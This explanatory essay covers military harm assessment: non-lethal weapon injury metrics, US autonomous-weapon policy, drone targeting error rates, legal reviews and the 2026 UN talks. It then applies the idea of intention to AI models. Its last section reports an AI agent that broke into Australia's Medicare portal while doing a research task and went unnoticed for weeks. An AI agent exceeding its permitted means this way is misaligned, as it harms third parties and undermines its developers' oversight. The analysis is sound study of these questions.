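An M795 shell generally becomes more useful as it becomes more lethal, but a non-lethal weapon has to hurt or disorient most people without seriously injuring many of them. A stronger dose usually increases both the intended effect and the serious injuries, so developers need to know what the weapon does to the body at each strength. DoD once had no clear method for determining this, and urgent orders allowed many non-lethal weapons to skip the usual tests.

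Department of Defense Instruction 3200.19, *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), now requires developers to estimate the chance of the desired effect and the "risk of significant injury," which depends on the medical care the target would need.

| Care index | Care the injured person needs | Does it count as significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First aid from the person or a companion | Only if the injury is permanent |
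| 1 | Emergency care, such as resuscitation | Yes |
| 2 | Surgery or other hospital care | Yes |

Deaths also count. A bruise from a sponge round would usually fall under index 0, while a broken rib that needed emergency care would count even if it healed fully. *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions* (Rush, 2018) describes the measure more narrowly, as the probability of a permanent injury when only basic first aid is available. This difference could change the result considerably, because many injuries that need a doctor are not permanent.

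The weapon must also cause the injury "directly." If a dazzled driver crashes into a wall, it is debatable whether the weapon directly caused the broken bones, but a commander at a checkpoint would want to know about that danger.

The officials who write a weapon's requirements set an acceptable risk of significant injury, usually as a percentage, and the service's test agency checks whether the weapon meets it. The percentage is a rate for a group, so it can't be used to predict what will happen to one person. If the risk is 1 percent and troops hit 200 people in a riot, they should expect two significant injuries, and the chance of at least one is about 87 percent.

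DoD ranks the evidence behind such an estimate on a scale from 1 to 9. Level 1 is a theory on paper. At level 4, researchers have studied the effect of different doses on small animals, and at level 6 they have used primates or other large animals. Level 9 includes operational tests with people or realistic substitutes, and data from live firing and use in the field. No weapon has to reach a particular level, so identical risk estimates for two weapons may be based on very different evidence.

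The independent Human Effects Review Board, whose members come from the services' medical and safety offices, examines the work. The program manager may present the case for the weapon but may not take part in the board's deliberations. The board writes an assessment, which the program can pass to the reviewing lawyer along with the required data on human effects.

Kapeles and Bir (2020), in *Human Effects Assessment of 40mm Nonlethal Impact Munitions*, show what such an assessment can involve. They studied one round with a sponge nose and another with a foam nose that breaks and releases powder. They began with the Blunt Criterion, a formula that estimates how badly a blow will injure the body:

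BC = ln [E / (W^(1/3) × T × D)]

E is the impact energy in joules, W is the person's mass in kilograms, T is the body wall thickness in centimeters, and D is the projectile width in centimeters. For a blow to the chest, researchers have linked a score of 0.37 to a 50 percent chance of an injury such as broken ribs.

An illustrative round that weighs 30 grams, measures four centimeters across and travels at 60 meters per second hits with 54 joules of energy. The score is about 0.04 for an 80-kilogram man with a body wall three centimeters thick, and about 0.38 for a 50-kilogram person with a body wall of 2.5 centimeters. The same shot is much more dangerous to the smaller person, so a risk estimate based on large young soldiers could mislead a commander facing a crowd that includes teenagers.

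The formula doesn't account for the projectile's softness, and a sponge nose spreads the blow more than a hard one does. Kapeles and Bir also fired at two kinds of surrogates, physical stand-ins for the body that earlier research had validated. Kapeles worked for the Safariland Group, which makes such rounds, so an independent check like the review board's is valuable.

The assessment of a non-lethal weapon covers both the pain its designers intend and the fractures they hope to avoid. The safety standard excludes planned harm, apart from the environmental exception, but this instruction shows that engineers and doctors can measure such harm when a policy requires it. The instruction covers only the people the weapon is used against. For a dazzling laser, it covers the driver's eyes, while ordinary safety procedures cover the operator's, even though the same beam can cause the same injury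 to both.

The officials who set the requirement decide how much injury is acceptable for the weapon in general, and a commander has to decide again for each use, because the measurements do not determine what is acceptable. A commander who knows that one person in 100 is likely to need emergency care can compare that risk with the danger of using rifles and have a medic ready before anyone fires.

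## Autonomous weapons and attacks nobody intended

A person chooses the target for an artillery shell, a dazzling laser or a sponge round. If an observer mistakes a farm truck for a military one, the shell has worked properly and investigators can attribute the error to the observer. An autonomous weapon does part of the observer's job. Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a valley for six hours to attack enemy armored vehicles, and the drone destroys a farm truck because its software classified the truck as armored. An engineer would call this a classification error, a matter of technical performance, while a lawyer would call it an attack on a civilian object, which the rule of distinction forbids.

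The drone may have attacked the truck without malfunctioning, because object-recognition software makes errors at a rate its developers can measure even when it works as built. Nobody intends the attack, but anyone who has read the test results can predict that such attacks will happen.

### What US policy means by an unintended engagement

The main US rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A missile fired at a particular column of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone programmed to attack any tank of a certain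 model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

The directive excludes unguided munitions such as the M795, munitions that an operator steers, cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. It also excludes mines, even though no operator chooses who sets one off.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as force used against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The farm truck falls under the first part. The second part might apply if the drone destroyed a real tank beside a crowded school.

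An engineer can usually identify a mishap without a lawyer, because the safety standard's definition depends on whether the harm was unintentional. The second part of the definition of unintended engagement depends on the law, so engineers trying to prevent such engagements need legal advice about what counts as one. The definition excludes incidental harm that the law permits. It also excludes deliberate crimes, because a commander who sent the drone against a column of refugees would be attacking the intended targets.

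A commander's intention is harder to define for an autonomous drone than for a shell. The drone's commander has not seen the targets and has chosen only a description of them, an area and a period. If the drone finds a tank nobody knew about, the attack still counts as intended because the tank fits the description. A tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender also fits, so the software would classify it correctly, but attacking the crew would be unlawful because the law protects people who have surrendered. By contrast, mistaking a boulder for a tank is a technical error that hurts no one.

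The directive counts human error, jamming, enemy decoys and unanticipated situations as failures, along with malfunctions and coding errors. Programs must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The U.S. Department of Defense explains that this means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. The directive sets no number for an acceptable level.

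### Testing and senior approval

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 version. The "appropriate levels" phrase has not changed since then, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and it has been central to the US position in the UN talks.

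An autonomous weapon must also finish its engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further operator input. The 2012 version had no limit on area. Scharre concludes that the department may no longer field an autonomous weapon unless it is limited in both time and area.

Before a weapon is fielded, testers must try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. They must also look for behavior nobody anticipated, check how it withstands cyberattacks and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Once it is in service, the program must monitor the weapon and its surroundings for changes that call for more tests. The 2012 version of the directive required testing to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, while the current one requires "sufficient confidence." Scharre calls this a softer requirement,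 but it is also more realistic, since no series of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary in charge of research for the first and the one in charge of acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets." Lawyers must complete a preliminary review by the first decision and a full review by the second. Department-wide policy does not tie the legal review of ordinary weapons to particular stages.

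Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The 2012 version exempted such defensive systems only where people were present and could shut the weapon down by hand. Scharre says the current version drops that condition. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior approvals in an urgent case, but the services would still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews.

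The directive divides the work among many offices:

| Office or person | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Oversees the policy, receives requests for approval and takes part in both decisions |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees standards for developmental testing and minimum thresholds for risk and reliability; takes part in the first decision |
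| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Takes part in the second decision; ensures that programs document why a weapon is exempt |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Evaluates whether tests in realistic conditions have met the standard |
| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Issues guidance on testing AI |
| Army, Navy, Air Force and other organizations that develop weapons | Design, test and monitor the weapon, have lawyers review it and certify that operators have been trained |
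| General Counsel | Gives guidance on significant legal issues and coordinates on the review of weapons that need senior approval |
| Combatant commanders | Use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval |
| Operators and those who direct them | Use the weapon with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |

These duties overlap when something goes wrong. After an attack on the farm truck, investigators might find that the tests included too few trucks, that the operator was poorly trained or that the commander chose a valley full of traffic. A different office is responsible for each of these failures. The directive requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand, with clear feedback and a clear way to switch functions off. It would be fair to blame an operator who had such controls and ignored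 a warning, but much less fair if the drone gave no sign of trouble before it fired.

### One thousand objects in a valley

Suppose the valley contains 1,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 20 are enemy armored vehicles and the rest are trucks, tractors, sheds, wrecks and boulders. The software detects 95 percent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects, and the drone attacks everything the software flags. These numbers are illustrative.

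| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the valley | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Objects the drone attacks | 19 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| Objects it leaves alone | 1 | 960.4 | 961.4 |

About 19 of 39 attacks, or 49 percent, are correct. The share is this low because non-military objects outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the non-military objects produces about as many attacks as a high detection rate among the military ones.

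Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging this weapon. The same software classifies about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 97.9 percent accurate, but a drone that never attacked anything would be correct on about 980, or 98 percent.

An engineer would probably start with the two rates, 95 percent and 2 percent. These describe the software and should stay about the same as long as the valley resembles the places where testers measured them. The engineer would count each of the 20 or so wrong attacks as a failure. On the safety standard's scale, the hazard would be Catastrophic and surely Frequent, so only the service's head of procurement could accept the risk.

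The engineer would also look for a way to reduce it, such as making the software flag an object only when the match is closer. If this lowered the detection rate to 70 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent, the drone would attack 14 armored vehicles and about two other objects. About 88 percent of its attacks would be correct, but it would miss six armored vehicles instead of one. An engineer can calculate this tradeoff, but whether it is worth making depends on what the enemy vehicles could do and who else is in the valley.

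A lawyer would care more about the 39 attacks. US reviewers ask whether forces can direct a weapon at a specific military objective, and a weapon that hits something else half the time in this valley meets that criterion poorly. A commander who knew the figures could hardly claim that this software's flag was enough to overcome the presumption that an object is civilian.

The lawyer would then need to know what the 20 wrong targets were. If they were boulders and burned-out wrecks, the army would have wasted ammunition. If they were trucks with drivers inside, up to 20 attacks might have killed civilians. A single false-alarm rate does not distinguish between these cases, so the lawyer should ask the testers to report errors by type of object.

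The place matters as much as the software:

| Military objects among 1,000 | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |

The lawyer might therefore find the drone lawful to use against a large armored force in a desert that civilians have left, and recommend that commanders keep it out of inhabited valleys. The law sets no percentage that a weapon must reach, and even the best row of the table contains 16 wrong attacks.

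If human crews would make more errors than the drone in the same valley, banning the drone could lead to more civilian deaths. But average error rates may make the software look safer than it is, because its errors are likely to repeat. A program that mistakes one tractor for an armored vehicle will probably make the same mistake with every tractor of that model, and a dozen of them may belong to one village. Human crews are less likely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

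The wrong attacks also fit poorly into the legal categories for civilian harm. The rule of proportionality deals with harm to civilians from an attack on a military target, but here the drone attacks the truck itself. An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime. However, a commander who has read the test report knows before the drone takes off to expect about 20 such mistakes, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether mistakes foreseen in such numbers are still honest. The US method for estimating civilian harm may not help much, because the analyst starts by drawing a zone around a known target, and this commander knows only which valley the drone will operate in.

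### Whether test results belong in a legal review

When a weapon chooses targets, its error rate is the best available evidence of whether forces can aim it at military objectives. DoD's view that poor performance is usually a practical problem is therefore hard to defend for these weapons, though it is reasonable for a shell that fails to explode.

In a 2012 article for the International Review of the Red Cross, Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson made an early case that reviewing complex weapons requires lawyers, engineers and operators to work together. Developers need to know the legal rules, and lawyers need to know how forces will use the weapon and what its technical limits are.

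Russell Buchan, a professor of international law, develops the argument for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). He writes that Article 36 does not require the lawyer to judge whether a weapon is efficient. But the lawyer must understand how developers trained the system and what the tests showed, usually with help from technical experts. If a private company built the system, those experts may have to come from the company.

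Reliability data can help reviewers set conditions on a weapon's use, as well as decide whether it is lawful at all. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it can tell fighters from civilians when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but that it is far less accurate when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders, so that they use the vehicle only when it can comply with the rule of distinction. Australia's guide to legal reviews similarly lets the reviewer find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations."

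The buyer should not accept the manufacturer's figures for a classifier without checking them. Buchan warns against relying on the seller's view that a weapon is lawful, and the same caution makes sense here because the observed failure rates of cluster submunitions have differed from the claimed rates.

The main objection is that lawyers cannot certify a system whose behavior nobody can explain. Developers often cannot say why a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern image recognition, classified an object as it did. Buchan accepts that a system may perform excellently in tests, but warns that without a sound technical explanation, its success may be "more luck than judgement." For example, if most of the tanks in the test pictures stood on dirt roads, the software might partly be recognizing dirt roads, and so pass the tests but later mistake a tractor on a dirt road for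 a tank.

Relying on past results is risky for other reasons too. Developers may have trained the system on incomplete, biased or artificial data. A system that keeps learning may behave differently after the tests. An enemy may deliberately trick the system, for instance by changing a school bus's appearance so that it is classified as a military transport.

Supporters of test evidence could reply that no army can fully explain how a human observer recognizes a tank. Armies train observers, test them and rely on the results. This is a good answer when the weapon will operate in conditions close to those of the tests, such as the open sea. It is weaker in a foreign town, because an unsure observer can ask someone or wait, and because people's errors are more familiar than a network's.

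More testing would help but would not remove the objection. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need to show the system about 3,000 non-military objects and get no false alarms. As with submunitions, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, and before a war a military may know little about the vehicles and buildings its weapons will encounter.

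Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defense or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control whenever forces use it. If no such condition is possible or adequate, the reviewer may have to find that forces cannot use the weapon lawfully. This seems better than refusing every unexplained system, because the reviewer can match the conditions to the evidence. But the reviewer needs the authority to impose conditions, and US lawyers can usually only recommend them.

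Depending on how serious an unintended engagement could be, US policy also requires designers to use technology that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Scharre links this new requirement to the spread of neural networks after 2012. But the directive does not specify how complete an explanation has to be, so an official could accept a rough account of which features in an image usually matter.

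### How often lawyers should review the same weapon

A shell can stay the same for decades, but engineers may update a drone's software every few weeks. Australia's guide extends the legal review of an autonomous weapon across its whole life, "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use." Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders took a similar position in a 2023 article on weapons reviews.

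Buchan disagrees with both. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and in his view an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. Lawyers must review network defence software again if a military modifies it to pursue attackers on their own networks, but they need not review a drone again if engineers only make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. He also thinks a weapon needs a new review when the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon does not.

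The best argument for review throughout a weapon's life is that its performance can change even if the weapon doesn't. If an army moves the drone from a desert where 200 of 1,000 objects are military to the valley where 20 are, the share of its attacks that are correct falls from 92 to 49 percent. An enemy who learns to disguise civilian vehicles could have a similar effect. A system that keeps learning is harder to review because it changes without anyone deciding to modify it, and someone has to notice the change before judging whether it is material.

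Constant review also has drawbacks. A military has few lawyers who understand this technology, so reviews of every small update could become a formality. Worse, an update that halved the false-alarm rate might wait for review while troops used the older, more dangerous version. The Army lawyers McKee and Colclough suggested that legal advisers in the field review other modifications. Doing the same for AI updates would be faster, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers would know enough about the technology to review a complex AI system.

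Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a material change. The U.S. Department of Defense requires new senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential." The list is useful because it includes the enemy and the place as well as the software. The rule is written for modified weapons, so it does not clearly cover an unchanged drone in a new valley, though the separate duty to monitor and retest the weapon does.

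A state could combine the two positions by having engineers monitor the weapon continuously and having lawyers review it again if its results fall outside the range they assumed. If the lawyer approved the drone expecting at least 90 percent of its attacks to be correct, a fall to 80 percent would trigger a new review, whatever the cause. This would work only if the military could find out what the drone had hit, which is often difficult in territory the enemy controls.

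### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts does most of the drafting.

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report with agreed elements for a future "instrument," a word that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. The report covers combinations of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers non-lethal force.

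The wording could greatly affect legal reviews. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination," while the final report requires only that the components operate together. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that can send data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the old wording clearly excluded the station. The new wording might include it, along with sensors and software that could contribute to choosing a target. Sari warns that states might then have to review such equipment under Article 36, and says it is unclear whether the experts intended this. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

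A wider definition would help reviewers consider all the systems involved in an attack. In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it and a third system may fire. A lawyer who examined only the missile would miss the step that decides whether the attack is lawful. But the combination of systems can change from one attack to the next, as EJIL: Talk! notes, so the lawyer may not be able to identify them all in advance.

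The talks have added little to the duty of review. One of the guiding principles the experts adopted in 2019 restates that duty in almost the same words as Article 36. Since then, Buchan reports, several states have proposed good practices for legal reviews, and France has recommended that governments exchange information about their procedures. Such exchanges would be voluntary, and most reviews remain secret.

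In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called for limits on autonomous weapons that would apply whatever a national reviewer concluded. It wants to ban those that target people directly and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A barn where a mortar team stores its ammunition would not qualify, because it is military only through the enemy's use of it. Under these limits, software would not have to make some of the hardest judgments in targeting law, such as whether a person is a fighter or whether a barn has become a military objective, but the drone could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

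Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in Geneva would open negotiations in November. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

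The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, then recommend whether it should be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favors a treaty, describes the conference's last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

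The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward," since ten years of discussions had not produced a mandate to draft an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold argues that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty outside the convention would avoid the veto, but the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons could decline to join, as the United States did with the ban on cluster munitions.

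## Whose intention counts when an AI model causes harm

When an armed drone destroys a farm truck by mistake, its developer, buyer and commander all intended it to destroy enemy armor. The manufacturer, buyer and crew of an M795 artillery shell also share a purpose, which is written in the concept of employment.

A general-purpose AI model usually has no such document. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model as a whole because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities, similarly, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes that assessors describe the conditions in which a model should work, such as the field, the users and the people affected, and assess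 each intended use separately. This description would partly substitute for a concept of employment, but only for uses that somebody has thought of and admits to.

### Three sources of intention

The US safety standard defines a mishap by "unintentional" harm without specifying whose intention matters. For a shell this hardly ever makes a difference. For an AI model the answer can change with the source of intention an investigator looks at:

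- **The developer's purpose** is what the company trained the model to do and allows people to do with it.
- **The user's purpose** is what the person making a request wants the result for. The user may hide it or lie about it.
- **The model's own behavior** is the set of steps the model takes to complete a task, including steps that nobody requested. Whether a model can intend anything in the human sense is a separate question. What matters here is that no person chose those steps.

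### What makes an output harmful but intended

An output is harmful but intended when the user asked for it, the model worked well and produced something accurate or functional, and the output causes harm or gives real help to someone who causes harm.

"Intended" describes the output, not necessarily the harm. A criminal who asks for software to lock a hospital's files may want a ransom without wanting to hurt patients. The definition also applies whether or not the harm is justified, so it covers attack software that a state uses lawfully in a war.

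"Worked well" is harder to define, because a developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests. If the criminal tricks the model into answering, the refusal has failed, and an engineer could reasonably log that as a malfunction. But the software still locks the hospital's files. The definition therefore measures performance against the user's request, so this output counts. The requirement that the answer really help the user excludes answers that add nothing to what the user could find in any library.

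### Four cases sorted by who intended the harm

Two of the following cases, the attack software written on request and the model built for a state, meet the definition. The wrong dose does not, because the answer was inaccurate, and the Medicare breach does not, because nobody asked for a break-in.

| Case | Who intended the harm | Mishap? | Normal or expected use? | Misuse? | Incidental harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
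| Wrong medical dose | Nobody | Yes | Yes, if the developer offers the model for medical questions | Only if the developer's terms exclude them | No, although the developer can predict an error rate |
| Attack software written on request | The user | Not for the user, but arguably for the developer | Not permitted, but predictable | Yes | Arguably, for a developer who foresaw it |
| Model built for a state's cyberattacks | Developer, buyer and user | Only if an attack goes wrong | Yes | Only against a forbidden target | Yes, for foreseen harm to civilians |
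| Breach of the Medicare portal | Nobody | Unplanned, but with little harm of the kinds the standard lists | Yes, the task was ordinary research | No | No, unless someone foresaw the breach |

Suppose a nurse asks a model how much of a drug to give a 20-kilogram child. The correct dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, or 200 milligrams, but the model misplaces a decimal point and answers 2,000 milligrams. Everyone wanted the right answer, so this is a mishap, and engineers can grade it like any other. If the model answers a million such questions a year, makes this error once in 10,000 answers, and staff catch 95 percent of the errors, about five children a year get the wrong dose. This harm, like the harm from unexploded submunitions, is predictable even though nobody wants it.

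Whether the nurse misused the model depends on the developer's terms. Asking about a dose is a normal use if the developer sells the model to hospitals. It is a misuse if the developer tells users not to rely on the model for medical advice, though few people would blame the nurse. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool. The report lists this example under "overreliance and intentional misuse," next to facial recognition used to watch people without their consent. It describes overreliance and malicious use separately within that category, but a count of the whole category would show little about how often users meant harm.

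The criminal who uses attack software to lock the hospital's files planned the event, so it is not a mishap from the criminal's point of view. The AI model's developer neither planned nor wanted the harm, and seen that way it fits the standard's definitions fairly well. Both readings are defensible because the drafters never had to choose between them.

A request for help with causing harm is misuse under the developer's terms. But if the developer knows that such requests arrive every week, they are also an expected use in the ordinary sense. The ICRC's guide on weapons reviews judges a weapon partly by how forces will predictably use it, and on that approach a developer could not dismiss the requests just because its terms forbid them.

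Green (2023), a safety specialist who worked for the Navy, treats misuse as a separate subject in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a presentation to a US defense industry conference. Green defines a mishap as "the unintentional event" and puts the use of machine learning to attack people under "Abuse," on a list of other safety issues that includes privacy and fairness. Green was not speaking for DoD, but this separation follows naturally from the military definitions.

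A model that a company builds to order for a state's offensive cyber work is the closest of the four to an artillery shell. The developer, the buyer and the user all want it to damage an enemy's systems, so this damage is the intended effect. If the attackers expect a civilian clinic on the same network to lose power, the outage is incidental harm. If a coding error causes the software to spread to another country, the spread is a mishap.

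The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would give such a model something like a concept of employment. It covers AI used in support of cyber operations that are "intended or reasonably likely" to have effects outside DoD's own systems. Before deployment, DoD would have to complete a legal review and document the intended missions, the intended targets or decisions, and the known ways the system can fail. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing. Because the bill includes effects that are only "reasonably likely", a developer could not avoid the review by describing an attack tool as research software.

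**The Medicare breach.** On 19 June 2026, an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

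OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response.

The military concepts fit this case worst. The breach was unplanned, but the standard's definition of mishap requires death, injury, illness, damage or loss, and reading files is not clearly any of these. The task was a normal use of the agent, and nobody misused it. To classify the breach as incidental harm, a lawyer would have to find a person who expected and accepted it. OpenAI accepted some risk by choosing to run the agent without the usual safeguards, but the published timeline does not show that anyone foresaw a break-in. The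 nearest concept is an unintended engagement, but the US directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

It is also doubtful that the agent malfunctioned, since it broke in competently and the data were relevant to its task. The failure was in a limit on the means it could use. An employer does not have to tell a human researcher not to commit burglary, but an agent's developer has to build that limit in and test it.

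In this case the developer and the user were the same company, so their purposes could not conflict, but the model's behavior still departed from those purposes. OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It is possible that for up to two months nobody at the company knew there was a breach to account for.

A related case was less clear-cut. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their maximum hacking ability. OpenAI had asked for hacking in that test, so any dispute about intention is over whether it intended that target. The same would be true if a drone sent to attack armored vehicles destroyed a truck.

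### Whether foreseeing misuse is like foreseeing civilian deaths

Developers know that some people will misuse their models. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million asks it for software to attack a hospital. If safeguards stop 90 percent of those 100 requests, ten people get the software. Before releasing the model, the developer can predict that this will happen about ten times, even though it cannot identify the people involved.

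A developer that releases a model expecting some hospital to suffer is in some ways like a commander who shells a barn expecting a family nearby to die. The law holds the commander answerable for going ahead. The developer also goes ahead, for the sake of its other users and its own revenue. Not knowing which hospital will suffer is a weak excuse, since a commander who fires cluster munitions doesn't know which farmer will find the unexploded bomblets either.

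The comparison fails because the hospital loses its files only if a criminal decides to attack it, whereas the shell can kill the family without anyone else making a decision. People do not usually hold a car manufacturer responsible for bank robberies, even though it can be sure that some robbers will drive its cars.

Treating the developer as an attacker would also give it an excuse it does not have now. The rule of proportionality lets a commander accept civilian deaths because the law of war already permits the attack on the barn. No similar body of law permits a company to accept patients' deaths in return for its customers' convenience.

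The criminal's choice matters less, however, when the developer still controls the tool. A car manufacturer is not present at the robbery, but a company that runs a model on its own computers produces the attack software when the criminal asks for it, and could refuse. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, gives up most of that control, so its main decision is whether to publish.

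The duty to take precautions therefore fits AI developers better than the rule of proportionality does. Regardless of who is to blame for an attack, a developer can test what the model will do for a criminal, refuse some requests, watch for patterns of abuse and leave dangerous skills out of training. Developers' own safety frameworks already include some of these steps. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of the intended purpose.

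An AI developer may be more like a state that supplies weapons than like a commander. The state has to answer for its choice of buyer and for the conditions it sets, such as the US limits on how buyers may use cluster munitions, even though someone else decides when to fire. But a state chooses each buyer, while the developer of a public chatbot accepts almost anyone who opens an account.

### How incident rules treat intended harm

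Rules on reporting AI incidents give these distinctions practical effect, because an official who could judge a harm may never hear of it if it falls outside the rules' definitions.

The most relevant US text is Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee draft from May 2026. It would require DoD to collect and analyze reports of AI incidents. An event would count if an AI system caused "unintended operational, safety, or security harm," or operated in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm of this kind. It would also count if the system operated outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails, or materially degraded performance or reliability, and neither of these grounds mentions intention.

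Like the safety standard, the draft does not specify whose intention counts. Suppose a clerk on a military base uses an approved model to write software that erases a rival's files. The clerk intended the harm, but the department did not. If the department's intention counts, the erasure is an incident. If the clerk's intention counts, it is an incident only if the model went outside its guardrails, which depends on whether someone had thought to forbid such software.

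In its client alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out another gap in the draft, which refers to "harms" beyond cyber incidents without defining them. The firm calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if they have to report every weakness.

A military has good reason to exclude intended harm from such a program, because every successful strike would otherwise need an incident report. But the word "unintended" may exclude foreseen harm too. Suppose an AI system recommends the barn as a target, the commander accepts the risk to the family, and two of them die. The system worked, stayed within its guardrails and did nothing unexpected. The program is supposed to find trends in the risks of AI, but it might receive no reports about how AI-assisted attacks affect civilians.

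The draft also borrows its emphasis on non-punitive reports from safety reporting. This suits honest mistakes, because people admit them more readily if they do not expect punishment. It does little about deliberate misuse, since the clerk who erased the files is unlikely to come forward.

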